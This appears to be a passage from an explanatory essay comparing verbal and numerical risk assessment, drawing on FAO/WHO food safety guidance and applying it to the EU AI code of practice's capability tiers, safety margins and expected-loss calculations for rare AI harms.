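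Their guidance includes a case where a very rough estimate is enough. If a change costs nothing, creates no new risks and would make an illness somewhere between 10% and 90% less likely, an official can approve it without knowing how common the illness is.

That stops being true once the change costs money, say £10,000 a year. If the illness now costs more than £100,000 a year, even a 10% reduction pays for the change. If the illness costs less than about £11,000, even a 90% reduction doesn't. Between those figures, the official needs a better estimate of either the cost of the illness or the size of the reduction.

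A description in words can also be enough when the evidence shows that a risk is practically zero, or so large that nobody would accept it. An incomplete assessment may be enough too. For example, reducing the number of bacteria in a food may be sensible even if nobody knows how many it takes to make someone ill.

FAO took a stricter view in its 2009 guidance. It found it hard to imagine a purely qualitative assessment being useful except in a few special cases, such as when fewer than about four factors affect the risk or when every factor pushes the risk the same way. If long storage increases the number of bacteria and cooking reduces it, words alone can't give the combined effect, just as combining a plus and a minus gave a question mark in the diagnostic networks. A qualitative argument can still show that a risk is smaller than one officials have already measured and accepted.

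FAO and WHO want the same thorough search for data, with sources and reasoning that others can follow, whichever form the result takes. Gathering and documenting the data usually takes the most time, so a qualitative assessment isn't always quicker than a quantitative one.

They call a label such as "low" largely meaningless unless the assessor says what counts as low. The label also gives little idea of what would change it. In their example, an assessor rates a product's risk "low", and new evidence then shows that 25% of the product was not stored frozen. An official can't tell from the label whether the risk is now "moderate".

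Conversely, if the share of contaminated food falls from 10% to 1%, most numerical models will show a clear reduction in risk, but a verbal rating may stay the same. FAO and WHO warn that this can make people distrust the assessment. Before accepting a label, an official can guard against this by asking the assessor what new finding would raise or lower it.

"Negligible" needs particular care because it can mean either that the assessor can't distinguish the risk from zero or that reducing the risk isn't worth the trouble. The second meaning includes a judgement about costs. An official who mistakes it for the first may not realise that the assessor has, in effect, made the decision.

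A quantitative model can show exactly how each piece of evidence affects the result, but fewer people can follow it than a qualitative one, so its errors may be harder to find. FAO and WHO suggest comparing qualitative and quantitative results where both exist, because a disagreement may reveal a mistake in either.

### Disagreements over scores

International bodies disagree on whether scores are useful. FAO and WHO consider them more consistent and less ambiguous than words. The World Organisation for Animal Health thinks they offer no advantage over a well-researched, transparent, peer-reviewed qualitative assessment. That objection is fair for scores without numerical limits, but less convincing for ranges, which a user can compare with a decision threshold.

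The 2021 guidance also repeats the older edition's mistake about adding order-of-magnitude scores, which can understate a risk but not overstate it. FAO and WHO include an amber zone between green and red partly because a risk may be overestimated, so one in the amber zone may turn out to be acceptable. With these scores, however, a risk placed in the green zone may belong in the amber one.

The error grows with the number of steps. Suppose five things must all happen for someone to fall ill, and each has a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it. Each scores 1, and the total of 5 means "very low", or less than 1 in 10,000. The true probability is about 3%, more than 300 times that limit. An assessor who has the five probabilities should multiply them and convert only the final result to a label.

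In trade, numbers can also reveal arbitrary differences in how strictly a country treats different risks, according to a World Trade Organization committee quoted by FAO and WHO. If a country bans one food over a risk of 1 in a million and allows another with a risk of 1 in 10,000, an exporter can point to the difference. That difference would be much harder to show if the country called both risks "low".

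### The EU code's estimates and tiers

The EU code's safety chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced AI models. It covers *systemic risks*, which are, broadly, large-scale harms that those models could cause. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

Under Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies must estimate the probability and severity of each such harm, but they can express the estimates in almost any form. Acceptable forms include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that pairs words such as "unlikely" and "high", and a matrix entry that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The chapter calls the ranges quantitative, although they are weak-quantitative.

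Measure 3.4 does not require companies to define the words. One company could use "moderate" for a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and another for 1 in 10. FAO and WHO would find such a label largely meaningless. The code does require companies to use methods that are at least state of the art and to justify their conclusions in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, so a company can't submit the word alone.

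Measure 4.1 is stricter. For each risk, a company normally has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The company must also describe in advance, in general terms, what safeguards each tier would require. A tier can therefore trigger safeguards without anyone estimating the probability of harm.

In an invented example, a company tests how well its model solves difficult problems in planning laboratory work. If the model scores at least 60%, the company places it in a tier for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Models in that tier get stronger filters and are available only to approved customers. The company needs a test score to apply this rule, but not an estimate of how many people want such a weapon.

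The company must also include a *safety margin* that allows for weak testing, later improvements to the model and people getting around the safeguards. The code does not set the size of the margin. Suppose better prompting has raised test scores by up to eight percentage points in the past, and the company expects updates to add another five before the next assessment. It could then apply the safeguards at a score of 47% instead of 60%. A model that scored 50% would get them although it had not reached the tier.

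Choosing a tier still involves an unstated judgement about probability. Suppose the safeguards cost €10 million a year and would halve the chance of a €10 billion disaster. By expected loss, they are worth having if the yearly probability of the disaster without them is above €10 million/(0.5 × €10 billion), or 1 in 500. A company that requires them at 60% is acting as though the probability at that level is at least 1 in 500. Laboratory results made it possible to estimate the threshold M7 implied for drug impurities, but nobody can do the same for disasters that have not happened.

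A capability tier resembles IARC's idea of a hazard, since both describe what something could do without accounting for exposure. Two equally capable models could be in the same tier but pose very different risks if anyone can download one and only approved laboratories can use the other. The code lets companies add risk estimates and other measures to their tiers, and these could reflect the difference.

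Unlike an IARC group, a tier comes with a commitment to act. If a company decides that the risks are unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding. However, the company defines what is acceptable, and it has an interest in selling the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the underlying law from 2 August 2026, including by requesting information or having a model recalled.

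### Numbers or tiers for rare AI harms

The main difficulty in quantifying these harms is estimating what people will do with a model from what it can do. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, AI systems can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but it remains very uncertain how much this adds to the real risk from biological and chemical weapons, because making them involves practical obstacles.

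An invented example shows how this uncertainty affects an estimate. Suppose between 1 and 10 groups a year try to carry out an attack, a model's help raises each group's chance of success by between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and a successful attack costs between €1 billion and €100 billion. Multiplying the lowest values gives an added expected loss of €100,000 a year, while multiplying the highest gives €10 billion a year.

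A safeguard that costs €50 million a year and halves this loss is worth buying if the loss is above €100 million. The range is far too wide to settle that, and reducing it to one number could be misleading, because two analysts could choose different numbers from the same ranges and give opposite advice. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is about €32 million, which makes the safeguard look too expensive. But if the three quantities are independent and each is spread evenly across its orders of magnitude, the average loss is about €180 million, which justifies buying it.

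As with the ammonia plant, a total alone is a poor guide, but the calculation behind it shows what to investigate. No exact count of the groups would settle the decision, but learning that the model's help adds only 1 in 10,000 would, because the loss could then be at most €100 million and the safeguard could at best break even.

The calculation also helps compare versions of a model. If a new version doubles the added chance of success and nothing else changes, the expected loss doubles, wherever it falls in the range. A company can use this to judge whether the new version needs more protection than the last, even if it has little idea of the total.

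Words are also hard to combine, which is a problem under Measure 4.1 because it requires companies to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, as well as each separate one. Three "moderate" risks don't add up to anything definite. But if each has a yearly probability between 0.1% and 1%, the chance that at least one of the harms happens in a year is between 0.1% and 3%, however the three are related.

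Tiers let a company test a model before it harms anyone and repeat the test after each update. The code also gives precaution a role when the data are too poor for a complete assessment. It is probably best to let the tier trigger the safeguards and to use rough numerical ranges to check whether the tier is set at a sensible level. Publishing a range would also give outsiders something to challenge. This is useful when the company wants to sell the model, because people who want to persuade tend to slant words more than numbers.

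Information about how people use the models could narrow some of the ranges. Records of attempted misuse, for example, might help estimate the number of groups in the calculation above, although they would miss anyone who avoided detection. Companies that have signed the code belong to a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the taskforce discussed on 17 July 2026 how data on real-world use and behaviour could support monitoring after release and assessments of systemic risk.

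The code already requires one kind of forecast that people can check. For each risk with tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts from several companies, but it must explain its assumptions. The company's own tests will later show whether the forecast was right, which gives much quicker feedback than waiting for a disaster.

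Suppose a company forecasts a 20% chance that its model will reach the next tier within a year, and the model does. The forecast's Brier score is 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. One such miss could be bad luck, but a company whose models repeatedly reach tiers earlier than it expected has a reason to start its safeguards sooner. The code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties that a safety margin may need to cover.
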